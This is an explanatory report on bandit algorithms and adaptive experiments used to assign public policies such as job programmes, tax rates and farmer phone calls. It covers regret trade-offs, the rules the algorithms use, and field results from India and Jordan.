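# Exploration versus exploitation when AI systems set policy for real populations

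## What does a government trade off when it learns by trying policies on people?

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises whenever someone must choose repeatedly among options whose results are uncertain. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on current evidence, while exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from its result. A government faces this trade-off when it does not know which of several programmes works best and can find out only by giving each to some people, some of whom would have done better under a different one. Officials have usually managed the trade-off by deciding how large a trial to run, but software can now decide case by case whether to explore or exploit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the result of the one it chose. Reinforcement learning, the wider family of trial-and-error methods, also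 covers problems in which each choice can change the situation for later choices.

Public agencies were making this trade before they had algorithms for it. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such algorithms in law and public policy, gives tax audits as an example. The US Internal Revenue Service audits between 0.5 and 1.1 percent of individual returns each year. It wants revenue, which favours auditing returns that look wrong, but it must also audit some that seem fine to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the whole population. If it only follows old patterns, it will miss new tax shelters, but searching too widely will waste auditors' time.

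### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 unemployed people will pass through an employment service, which can offer each of them programme A or programme B. 20 percent of people find work under A and 25 percent under B, but nobody knows either figure. Researchers call each programme an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and call the measured outcome that the service wants to raise, here a job, the reward. If everyone got B, 25,000 people would find work, compared with 20,000 under A. A service that chose one programme for everyone by a single coin toss, and never looked at the results, would on average get 2,500 fewer people into work than if it had given everyone B.

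The service could instead run a randomised trial: assign some people to A or B by chance, with probabilities that it fixes in advance, and then give everybody else the arm that did better. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, analyse this plan, which economists call test-and-roll. Let N be the whole population, m the number in the trial (half in each arm) and Δ the gap between the arms. Then

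expected loss = (m/2) × Δ + (N − m) × Δ × P(the worse arm wins)

During the trial, half of the m participants get the worse arm, which causes a loss of (m/2) × Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two arms. The expected loss after the trial is the number of people still to be served, times Δ, times the chance that the trial picked the wrong arm.

That chance can be high. With 100 people in each arm, A should produce about 20 jobs and B about 25, but luck will typically shift each count by about four. The difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 0.059, which is more than the true gap of 0.05. Under the normal approximation that Kawato and Sakaguchi use, A comes out ahead about one time in five. The trial loses an expected 100 × 0.05 = 5 jobs, and the expected loss afterwards is 99,800 × 0.05 × 0.198, or about 990 jobs.

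| People per arm | Jobs lost in the trial | Chance that A wins | Expected jobs lost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20% | about 990 | about 995 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.4% | about 18 | about 68 |
| 5,000 | 250 | almost none | almost none | about 250 |

Increasing the trial from 100 to 1,000 people per arm loses 45 more jobs but saves about 970. Increasing it again to 5,000 loses another 200 and saves 18. The service's total expected loss is smallest, at 67 jobs, with about 1,100 people per arm.

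The service could pick that size only if it already knew the gap, which the trial is meant to measure. If B's true rate were 20.5 percent instead of 25, the best trial would include about 26,000 people, not 2,200. Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that, under the same normal approximation, a two-arm trial on more than a third of the population is always worse than one on exactly a third, whatever the gap and however noisy the outcome. They can't rule out any size below that ceiling without some knowledge of the gap. With three or more arms, the ceiling holds only if outcomes vary equally under every arm. In simulations they fitted to a large US job-training experiment, the best trial size came close to the ceiling, because a small effect is hard to detect when people's outcomes vary so much for other reasons.

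Researchers call both losses regret, stated here per person. In-sample regret is how much worse participants fare on average than if all had received the best arm. In the example it is 2.5 percentage points at every trial size, because half of the participants lose 5 points each; a larger trial only raises the number of people affected. Policy regret is how much worse the policy adopted after the experiment is than the best one tested. It is zero if the government adopts B and 5 points if it adopts A, averaging about 1 point with 100 people per arm and 0.02 points with 1,000.

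Regret compares the service with one that knew the best policy from the start. Exploration cost is narrower. It is the expected loss to people who get a policy for its information value instead of the one believed best for them. There is no such loss when the trial starts, because nobody has a reason to prefer B to A, but it appears as results come in. Suppose the service has seen 1,000 results per arm, with B five percentage points ahead, and sends another 4,000 people to A to be sure. By its own estimate, it is giving up 200 jobs.

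### Why always choosing the leader fails

A trial with fixed assignment probabilities is pure exploration for as long as it runs, according to *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from the research network EGAP. An adaptive experiment changes its assignment probabilities as results arrive, usually so that later participants more often get an arm that is doing well. Kasy and Sautmann, in *Adaptive experiments for policy research*, argue that this suits governments, which often want to know quickly which version of a programme to adopt and have less need to measure its effect precisely. An adaptive trial still needs many people to identify the best arm when its advantage is small. EGAP simulated one with nine arms, eight of which succeeded 10 percent of the time. The trial identified the ninth after 2,300 people when that arm succeeded 20 percent of the time, but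 needed 23,810 when it succeeded 12 percent of the time.

The simplest adaptive rule would give each new person whichever arm has the best record so far. It never explores on purpose, and it can go wrong almost at once. If the service starts with one jobseeker in each programme, there is a 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 probability that the person in A finds work and the person in B does not. A's success rate is then 100 percent and B's is zero. A's rate will fall towards 20 percent as more people go through it, but it can never reach zero, so nobody else ever gets B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes this as the classic failure of a rule that only exploits. The employment service would have a 15 percent chance of losing nearly 5,000 jobs, or about 750 on average, and its records would give no sign of the mistake.

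The service sees only the result of the arm it chose, which Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, treat as the defining feature of every bandit problem. If early luck makes A look too good, results from the next people in A correct the estimate, but if it makes B look too bad, nobody goes to B and the estimate stays wrong. A longer warm-up does not eliminate this problem. With ten people in each arm, B produces at most one job about 24 percent of the time, and if A's ten did moderately well, B may never be tried again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures have a substantial probability even after many initial samples. However, Slivkins and colleagues show that the leader-only rule can succeed when people differ enough from one another and their results follow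 a simple enough pattern, because the variety of cases provides the exploration.

In 1952, the mathematician Herbert Robbins published a rule that avoids permanently abandoning an arm because of poor early results. As the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes it, the rule chooses the arm that appears better, except at a sparse set of prescribed times, when it must choose the arm with fewer trials so far. As the number of trials grows, the average reward approaches that of the better arm. Modern assignment formulas are more refined, but they also allow a return to an arm that started badly.

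Robbins was apparently unaware that William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, had posed the same problem in 1933. Thompson saw no reason why doctors should gather a large number of observations before letting any of them guide treatment, and he proposed using the data from the start, however meagre. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes his remark that this would matter where data accumulate slowly or "the individuals treated are valuable". The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". The name "two-armed bandit", a play on the old nickname for a slot machine, first appeared in a 1956 paper.

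### Who pays and who gains

The slot machine comparison is misleading in one respect, because a gambler who wastes coins on the poorer machine later profits from having learned which one is better, while the jobseekers who lose out in a trial are mostly not the ones who benefit from it. In the trial with 1,000 per arm, the jobseekers whom the service sent to A miss out on 50 jobs, and the benefit goes to the 98,000 who come after them. Few of those who lost out will return to the service and benefit from what it learned, and those who do will have been out of work in the meantime. Slivkins and colleagues make the same point about online services, where the current user bears the burden of exploration and future users get most of the benefit.

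An adaptive experiment can shrink the group that gets the worse policy by assigning later participants to the better one, but it can do little for the people who came first. The sums above also treat one person's lost job as cancelled out by another person's new job. The formula therefore assumes that a state may offset one citizen's loss against another's gain, which is a moral question.

### How much of the choice officials hand over

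The arithmetic is the same whether a civil servant or a computer assigns the jobseekers, but officials can delegate more or less of the decision. It helps to distinguish three degrees of delegation. In the mildest, advice, a system forecasts or recommends and an official decides. The system might report that programme B seems to work better for people over fifty. With assignment, officials pick programmes A and B and set jobs as the reward, and the system decides which jobseeker gets which programme. With goal-setting, the system chooses both the policies and the objective. It could drop A, design a programme C, and start counting earnings instead of jobs.

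Governments increasingly use AI to design and implement policies and services, and thousands of projects are under way, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. Progress has been slower in some areas, including policy evaluation, and many initiatives remain pilots, according to the CADE Project's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* finds that only 10 of 36 member countries report measuring any impact of their AI uses. However many people a system handles, it cannot learn which policy works unless outcomes are measured, because it has no reward to learn from.

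Published accounts of assignment concern narrow tasks. Kasy and Sautmann describe two programmes, both run by non-governmental organisations. In one, an algorithm chose among six ways of telephoning farmers in India. In the other, an algorithm divided refugees in Jordan among forms of job-search support. The public-sector cases in the survey by Henderson and colleagues mostly involve testing and inspection, such as deciding which travellers to test for Covid-19 at a border or which neighbourhoods should get test kits. In all of these cases, people had already decided what the options were and what counted as success.

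Governments are moving towards agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. This gives software more to do, but not necessarily more say over aims. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment, fraud detection, permits and document processing as tasks for such systems. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, September 2026) describes an arrangement in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries and the system works out the steps. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan, which is to move half of its federal government's operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years. In August, officials there were still laying the groundwork for rules on which tasks an autonomous agent may take over, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre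 dans le dur* (2026).

News reports and official documents up to early December 2026 record no government that has delegated goal-setting to an AI system. Albania comes closest in name. Its state information-society agency built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank, as Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prime Minister Edi Rama then presented a new public procurement system in which Diella is to support every step, but humans would still make the decisions, according to the government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Even this supporting role was partly a plan, since the economy minister gives the following autumn as the target for introducing AI into procurement in the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale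 në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

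## How does an adaptive algorithm decide who gets which policy?

Once officials have delegated assignment, the software needs a rule for using the results so far to choose the next person's policy. In the earlier employment service example, programme A gets 20 percent of people into work and programme B gets 25 percent. For now, we assume that the service learns each jobseeker's result before placing the next one.

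### Four rules for the next jobseeker

A fixed equal split is the easiest rule to run. With k arms, each person gets each arm with probability 1/k, regardless of earlier people's outcomes. The service measures both programmes about equally well, but in-sample regret never falls, however much the service learns.

*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) defines epsilon-greedy as a rule that gives the next person the arm with the best record with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all the arms. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the leader gets 95 percent of people and the other arm 5 percent. An unlucky start can no longer exclude B permanently, because B keeps getting people and its record recovers. However, the rule never stops exploring, so long after B has proved better, one jobseeker in twenty still goes to A, which loses about 250 jobs per 100,000 people. With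 many arms, the rule also explores inefficiently, because a hopeless programme gets as many people as a close runner-up.

Upper confidence bound rules direct exploration to the arms with the least evidence. They score each arm by its success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the next person gets the arm with the highest score. In a widely used version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002,

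score = success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of people so far and n is the number who got that arm. Suppose that 900 people have gone to B and 100 to A, with success rates of 25 and 20 percent. B scores 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37 and A scores 0.20 + 0.37 = 0.57, so A gets the next person despite its poorer record. A's bonus shrinks each time someone goes there and creeps up while nobody does, which means that the rule never drops an arm for good. This version is cautious. If the observed rates stayed at their true values, it would lose about 270 jobs over 100,000 people, slightly more than epsilon-greedy.

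Thompson sampling, proposed by Thompson in 1933, uses a probability instead of a bonus. The next person gets each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the results so far, that this arm is the best one. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) sets out the calculation for a yes/no outcome such as finding a job. Before any results arrive, the service treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each programme, a distribution written as Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so after s successes and f failures the distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). To place a jobseeker, the computer draws one random value from each programme's distribution and assigns the programme with the higher draw. The jobseeker's result then updates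 that programme's distribution.

In the example where the leader-only rule failed, the first person in A finds work and the first person in B does not. A now has Beta(2, 1), with a mean of two thirds, and B has Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. B's draw still beats A's one time in six, so B soon gets another jobseeker. After 100 people in each programme, with 20 successes in A and 25 in B, the probability that B is better is about 80 percent, which is also the probability that B gets the next jobseeker. With 200 and 250 successes out of 1,000 each, it is 99.6 percent. Exploration decreases as evidence builds up, without anyone having to set an exploration rate.

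Public agencies usually learn results in batches, which affects the choice of rule. A plain upper confidence bound rule gives a whole batch the same arm, because the scores do not change until new results come in. Thompson sampling splits the batch among arms, and Kasy and Sautmann's version gives each arm a share equal to its probability of being best.

### Why the best rule for participants is not the best for later policy

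In 1985, Herbert Robbins and the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved a limit on how well any rule can treat the people inside an experiment. A rule that performs reasonably well whatever the true success rates must keep giving some people the worse arm, because it can never be certain which arm that is. If T people pass through the experiment and T is large, the number who get A must be at least about

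ln T / KL, where KL = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

and a and b are the success rates of A and B. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast results from A would reveal that its success rate differs from B's. For rates of 0.20 and 0.25 it is 0.0070. Out of 100,000 jobseekers, about 1,640 must therefore go to A, at a loss of 82 jobs. The best-sized trial in the earlier example lost only 67, but its size depended on knowing the gap. The limit also rises very slowly. With a million jobseekers instead of 100,000, it is only a fifth higher.

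Kasy and Sautmann note that Thompson sampling's regret also grows in proportion to log T, so in the long run no rule can beat it by more than a constant factor. But to achieve this, the share of people it assigns to the weaker arms must shrink towards zero, roughly as log(T)/T, so it almost stops learning about those arms.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz showed in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) that this conflict is unavoidable. The less regret a rule allows during the experiment, the more it must risk in the choice that follows. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), states the result as a formula:

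policy regret ≥ e^(−C × total in-sample regret)

Here C is a constant that depends on how outcomes vary. In a long enough experiment, an equal split will pick the right policy more reliably than Thompson sampling, even though it treats participants much worse. The chance of misjudging A falls exponentially with the number of people who have tried it, n, roughly as e^(−cn). Under an equal split, n is half of everyone, so doubling the experiment roughly squares the chance of a wrong final choice, turning 1 percent into 0.01 percent. If n grows only with log T, as it does under Thompson sampling, then e^(−cn) becomes a power of T, and doubling the experiment only divides the chance of error by a fixed number.

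### Exploration sampling

If all that matters is picking the right policy at the end, a best assignment plan exists in principle. The planner starts from the last batch, works out the best assignment for every possible set of earlier results, and then works backwards. For an experiment with six arms and 10,000 people, Kasy and Sautmann's formula implies that a computer would have to store on the order of 10⁴⁴ intermediate results. They therefore propose a shortcut called exploration sampling. If p is an arm's probability of being the best, then

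arm's share of the next batch = p(1 − p) ÷ (sum of p(1 − p) over all arms)

The factor 1 − p shifts people from an arm that is already the clear favourite to its closest rivals. The probabilities below are from the end of Kasy and Sautmann's telephone trial in India. Under Thompson sampling, each arm's share would equal p.

| Probability of being best, p | p(1 − p) | Share under exploration sampling |
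|---|---|---|
| 0.754 | 0.185 | 45% |
| 0.126 | 0.110 | 27% |
| 0.073 | 0.068 | 17% |
| 0.027 | 0.026 | 6% |
| 0.011 | 0.011 | 3% |
| 0.009 | 0.009 | 2% |

The leader's share drops from 75 to 45 percent, and the runner-up's more than doubles. Thompson sampling would produce the same shares if the computer redrew whenever it was about to give two people in a row the same arm, so no arm can get more than half of a batch. With two arms, p(1 − p) is identical for both, so exploration sampling is just an equal split, and the employment service would gain nothing from it. Kasy and Sautmann designed it for three or more policies, where it can stop assigning people to the clear losers.

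Exploration sampling is close to another rule, top-two Thompson sampling. For each person, this rule makes Thompson draws until two different arms have come up, then assigns the first with probability β and the second with probability 1 − β. At β = 1 this is ordinary Thompson sampling, and Qin and Russo report that at β = 1/2 it matches exploration sampling in large populations. Officials can therefore use β to trade off participants' results against a quick decision. In Qin and Russo's simulation, with six arms and a population of 100 million, lowering β from near 1 made the experiment much shorter and barely changed total regret. Top-two sampling also had a shorter experiment and lower total regret than epsilon-greedy, because it moved people away from clearly inferior arms. Their theory assumes a population so large that the benefit of finding the best arm far outweighs the losses during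 the search.

Any of these rules can treat different groups differently. A contextual bandit calculates p separately for each group, so jobseekers over fifty might mostly get B while younger ones are still divided between the two. Small groups produce few results, so Kasy and Sautmann suggest a statistical model in which each group has its own success rates, but results from one group also shift the estimates for the others. They also point out that the reward doesn't have to be an average. If the government cares about poverty or inequality, the algorithm can calculate how often each arm would be best by that measure and apply the same formula.

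### How the rules compare in simulations

To see how much these differences matter at realistic sizes, Kasy and Sautmann took the average results of three published field experiments, treated them as the truth, and simulated each experiment 100,000 times. One was a 2010 study by Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro on pricing a water disinfectant in Zambia, with about 1,000 participants. With ten batches of 100, the results were:

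| Rule | Policy regret | Chose the best arm | In-sample regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration sampling | 0.0008 | 98.9% | 0.0701 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.0013 | 98.2% | 0.0416 |
| Equal split | 0.0051 | 93.3% | 0.1776 |

Exploration sampling led to the best later policy, and Thompson sampling gave participants the best outcomes during the experiment. Both beat the equal split on every measure. These results don't contradict Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, whose comparison concerns very long experiments. With 1,000 people and several poor arms, Thompson sampling gains more by abandoning the poor arms than it loses by neglecting the next-best ones.

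The choice between the two adaptive rules depends on how many people will later get the chosen policy. Compared with Thompson sampling, exploration sampling loses about 29 successes among the 1,000 participants but gains one for every 2,000 people who later get the policy. It produces more successes overall only if the policy will reach more than about 57,000 people. Kasy and Sautmann leave participants' welfare out of their objective, which they consider justified when participants are few relative to the population.

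The advantage was smaller in the other two experiments. In simulations based on a study by Cohen, Dupas and Schaner, where the best arms had similar outcomes, policy regret was 0.0060 for exploration sampling, 0.0061 for Thompson sampling and 0.0085 for the equal split. No rule picked the best arm more than 60 percent of the time, but picking a nearly equal arm reduced the average outcome only slightly.

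An agency can benefit from updating its experiment just once. In the simulations based on the Zambian study, exploration sampling with two batches cut policy regret from 0.0051 to 0.0017, about four fifths of the improvement that ten batches brought. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2026) extends the two-batch approach to policies that vary by degree, such as subsidies of different sizes. Its method uses the first batch to work out which unknowns matter most for the final decision, and designs the second batch to measure those. Applied to data from Progresa, a Mexican programme that pays families whose children attend school, the method reduced estimated policy regret by up to 70 percent compared with the original design. That would raise graduation rates by about 1.5 percentage points.

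### The corrected theorem

Kasy and Sautmann's 2021 paper also included a theorem about exploration sampling in very long experiments. It had three parts:

1. The best arm's share of participants approaches one half.
2. The other arms divide the remaining half in fixed shares, such that the evidence against each of them grows at the same pace.
3. Expected policy regret falls exponentially, and no rule that gives the best arm half of the participants can make it fall faster.

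Part 3 was wrong. Ariu, Kato, Komiyama and McAlinn gave a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021). They also found an error in the statement of part 2 and technical problems in the proof of part 1.

The proof did not account for rare disasters. A rule might almost always divide people sensibly but, in an experiment with T batches, have a 1/T chance of sending nearly everyone to the worst arm. Expected policy regret averages over all runs, including the disasters, and because 1/T shrinks far more slowly than an exponential, the average cannot fall exponentially.

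Two months after the critique appeared, *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) presented a new version. It keeps part 1, restates part 2, and replaces part 3 with a result about the evidence within a single experiment. As data accumulate, the calculated probability that the truly best arm is not the best shrinks as fast as it can under any rule that gives that arm half of the participants. The policy regret the experimenter would expect from those data shrinks at least as fast. The new version drops the guarantee about the average over many repetitions of the experiment.

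The counterexample matters little in practice for a government comparing six policies. It needs more than 10³⁴⁷ arms, although Kasy and Sautmann presume that counterexamples with fewer arms exist, and the simulations did not rely on the theorem. But exploration sampling has not been proven optimal, so optimality is not a reason to choose it. Qin and Russo note that it is uncertain whether any rule can be best across all problems when the length of the experiment is fixed in advance.

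### Keeping a minimum of exploration

Thompson sampling can leave so few people in the weaker arms that the government learns little about them, and the shifting probabilities can also bias simple estimates. Tempered Thompson sampling, the rule behind the experiment with refugees in Jordan, guarantees every arm a minimum share. With probability γ the person gets an arm from an equal split, and otherwise the computer uses Thompson sampling:

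probability of getting an arm = γ/k + (1 − γ)p

With γ = 0.2 and the six probabilities in the table above, the leading arm gets 64 percent of people instead of 75, and the weakest arm gets 4 percent instead of 1. Setting γ to 1 produces an equal split, and setting it to 0 produces ordinary Thompson sampling.

How large γ should be depends on what precision is worth. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, put precision and participants' losses into a single measure:

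loss = λ × (sum of the typical errors in the arms' estimated results) + (1 − λ) × (average in-sample regret)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the experimenter cares about precision. If the experimenter somehow knew the true results, the best plan would give almost everyone the best arm, and each other arm a share of about

[λσ / (2(1 − λ)Δ)]^(2/3) × N^(−1/3)

where N is the number of participants, σ is the standard deviation of results under that arm and Δ is its distance from the best arm. Arms with noisier results get more people, and arms that do more harm get fewer. For the employment service with λ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, A's share is about 5.4 percent, or 5,400 people. That is more than three times the 1,640 from Lai and Robbins's formula. The extra people halve the standard error of A's estimated success rate, from about 1 percentage point to about half a point.

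Since nobody knows the true results in advance, Lin and colleagues propose three rules that approach this plan as data come in. The simplest resembles tempered Thompson sampling, except that the exploration rate falls over time in proportion to t^(−1/3). It might be 10 percent for the thousandth person and about 2 percent for the hundred-thousandth. The most elaborate rule re-estimates the formula after almost every result. Lin and colleagues prove that the total loss falls at the same rate, N^(−1/3), under all three rules. In practice, though, the losses can differ. In a simulation with eight arms, 1,000 participants and λ = 0.5, the elaborate rule had a loss of 1.45, compared with 1.38 for a plan based on the true results. The simple rule had a loss of 1.78, no better than the 1.77 of an equal split. It cut in-sample regret from 1.75 to 0.45, but its worse estimates cancelled out that gain.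 The simple rule did better in other simulations where one arm was far ahead of the rest.

Adaptive assignment can also be used purely to improve precision. If results vary much more under one arm than under the others, an experiment should assign more people to that arm. With four arms whose standard deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 5, Lin and colleagues calculate that the ideal split would reduce total squared error by 43 percent compared with an equal one. For the employment service, the reduction would be only about 0.2 percent, because a success rate of 20 percent produces almost as much variation as one of 25 percent.

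### Learning a tax rate when welfare is unobserved

Every rule so far needs a reward that the government can observe, but what it can observe may be a poor guide to how well people are doing. *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2025) studies a government that wants to raise welfare but can observe only behaviour. For example, an algorithm that tried out different levels of unemployment benefit and kept whichever produced the most employment might settle on the level that leaves the unemployed worst off.

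Their basic model is a tax on a single good. People arrive one at a time, and each has a private value v, between 0 and 1, for the good. The government sets a tax x, and the person buys if v is at least x. A purchase contributes

x + w(v − x)

to social welfare, where x is public revenue, v − x is what the buyer gains, and w is the weight that the government gives to private gains. If the person does not buy, the contribution is zero. The government sees only whether the person bought, never v.

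The government can still work out the gain indirectly. A buyer who values the good at 0.8 would also have bought at a tax of 0.5 or 0.7, so the average gain at a tax of 0.25 equals the area under the demand curve above 0.25. To measure that area, the government must charge some people higher taxes and see how many still buy, even when it already knows those taxes are bad policy. An ordinary bandit algorithm never has to return to an arm it has ruled out.

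This extra exploration increases regret. In a standard bandit problem with a fixed set of arms, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as T^(1/2), where T is the number of people. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that it grows as T^(2/3) in the tax problem. For a million people, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Both rates are much higher than Lai and Robbins's log T limit because they cover the hardest possible case for each T, while the log T limit assumes success rates that stay fixed as T grows.

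The proof constructs a case in which the best tax is either 0.25 or 1, the two differ in welfare by an amount proportional to ε, and the government can learn which is better only by trying taxes in between that are clearly worse. It must assign those taxes to about 1/ε² people to find out, with a substantial welfare loss for each. Guessing wrong lowers welfare by about ε for each of the T people. Regret is therefore at least on the order of the smaller of 1/ε² and εT. The government is worst off when the two are equal, at ε = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3).

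Their algorithm, Tempered Exp3 for Social Welfare, almost reaches this limit. It works on a grid of possible taxes and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a tax at random, usually favouring those with high estimated welfare, but with probability γ giving every tax on the grid an equal chance.
2. Observe whether the person buys. Count a purchase as 1 divided by the probability of having picked that tax, so that rarely tried taxes do not look unpopular merely because few people faced them.
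3. Add up estimated demand at all higher taxes to estimate buyers' gains at each tax.
4. Combine these gains with revenue, and update the probabilities for the next person.

The guarantee holds however people's preferences shift over time, for instance with the business cycle. If preferences are stable and the welfare curve is concave, so that no dip separates two good taxes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bring regret back down to about T^(1/2) with a search that keeps narrowing the range of taxes it tries.

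The algorithm cannot choose w, the weight on a citizen's gain relative to public revenue, so someone has to set it. The basic model measures that gain by what the person would pay and assumes that income does not affect demand. A poor household that needs the good but cannot afford it would therefore appear to value it little. In an extension to income tax, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the weight vary with people's earning capacity, so a government can count gains to poorer people more heavily.

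## What have adaptive algorithms done in public programmes?

Researchers running a simulation know the true success rates and get outcomes on schedule, but a real programme has to measure its outcomes, sometimes months later, and rarely has an equal split running alongside for comparison. Three field deployments from 2019 and 2020, and one test on past tax audits, give some indication of what adaptive assignment achieves under those conditions. The deployments in India and Jordan offered people help. Greece's border tests and US tax audits burden some people for the benefit of others, which changes who loses out from exploration.

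### Telephone calls to farmers in India

Precision Agriculture for Development is a non-governmental organisation that works with governments to advise farmers by phone. In 2019 it was enrolling rice farmers in one Indian state through automated calls, and it wanted to know which kind of call would get the most people to answer five questions. Kasy and Sautmann designed the experiment around exploration sampling, their rule for assigning fewer people to options that are clearly doing worse while still comparing the leading option with its rivals.

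The government partner supplied a list of phone numbers, from which the organisation set aside 10,000 valid ones that were not on India's do-not-disturb list. Starting on 3 June, it called a new batch of about 600 farmers every other day. Before each batch, a computer used the results so far to decide how many farmers should get each of six methods. After 17 batches, the results were:

| Time of call | Text message beforehand | Farmers called | Completed the call |
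|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 1 hour ahead | 3,931 | 19.3% |
| 10 am | 24 hours ahead | 2,234 | 17.9% |
| 10 am | none | 903 | 16.1% |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours ahead | 1,485 | 18.0% |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour ahead | 1,081 | 16.8% |
| 6:30 pm | none | 366 | 14.5% |

In total, 1,804 farmers (18.04 percent) completed the call. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that an equal split would have achieved 17.15 percent, or 89 fewer completed calls. Nobody ran an equal split, so they averaged the estimated success rates of the six methods.

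Exploration did little harm here. Only 366 farmers got the least successful kind of call, compared with about 1,670 under an equal split. Those 366 were about five percentage points less likely to complete the call than farmers who got the best kind. Giving everyone the best kind would have produced about 120 more completed calls. Each of those 120 farmers lost a chance to join an advice service, which is a much smaller loss than losing a job or a course of medicine.

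The leading method beat the runner-up by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the experiment left some doubt about which was better. The organisation did not need to be sure, because choosing the wrong one of the two would do little harm. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured completed calls, not whether farmers went on to use the advice or harvested more rice. It could therefore identify the best way to enrol farmers without showing whether enrolling them was worthwhile.

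### Job support in Jordan

Finding work can take months, whereas a phone call succeeds or fails within a day. In 2016, Jordan agreed to provide 200,000 work permits for Syrian refugees in exchange for trade concessions and financing. In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2021) tested ways to help Syrians and Jordanians find jobs, in a programme that the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, ran in three Jordanian cities. Between February and November 2019, 1,663 Syrians and 2,107 low-skilled Jordanians joined, only 2 percent of whom had a wage job at the start.

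Everyone received 4 Jordanian dinars (about $5.60) and a flyer about job interviews. The control group got nothing more. Everyone else also got one of three kinds of support:

- **Cash:** 65 dinars (about $92), which staff suggested spending on the job search, although people could use it as they liked.
- **Information:** guidance from a member of staff, with videos and leaflets, on how to handle interviews and what rights employees have.
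- **Planning:** a four-week job-search calendar, with text reminders for people who sent in their goals.

The algorithm was tempered Thompson sampling with γ = 0.2, so everyone had at least a 5 percent chance of getting each of the four arms. It calculated separate probabilities for 16 groups defined by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. Its reward was whether the person had a wage job six weeks later, according to a short phone survey. It had no results for the first six weeks, so it began with an equal split.

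The six-week results gave the algorithm almost no basis for favouring one kind of support over another. In the control group, 4.9 percent of people had a job, and no kind of support changed that rate by more than 0.6 percentage points. Assignment stayed close to an equal split in most groups, but among women with less schooling and no work experience, the share getting cash rose to about 60 percent by the end. Caria and colleagues estimate that adaptive assignment raised six-week employment by 0.2 percentage points compared with an equal split, or about eight jobs among 3,770 people.

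Later surveys gave a very different picture for the Syrians. The table shows the share of the control group in work and the difference that each kind of support made, in percentage points:

| Syrians | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group in work | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Cash | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Planning | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |

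By four months, cash had raised Syrians' employment by 3.8 percentage points and their earnings by about 65 percent. The employment effect has a p-value of 0.027, but the equivalent figure is 0.081 after a correction for testing three kinds of support, which makes the evidence less firm. None of the three kinds of support measurably improved employment among Jordanians. The peer-reviewed version, *An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), likewise reports small immediate effects and a sizeable later effect of cash on Syrians.

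The six-week survey missed an effect that was clear two weeks later, and Caria and colleagues suspect that much of the difference came from who was asking. A stranger phoned at six weeks, but the call at two months came from the employment officer who had enrolled the person. Many Syrians worked informally and may have been willing to admit it only to someone they knew. Much of the increase at two months was in jobs that paid just under the legal minimum wage, which supports this explanation. The algorithm may therefore have spent most of a year optimising a measure that left out many of the jobs people had found. The researchers had chosen that measure mainly because the International Rescue Committee and its donors wanted people to be in formal employment at six weeks.

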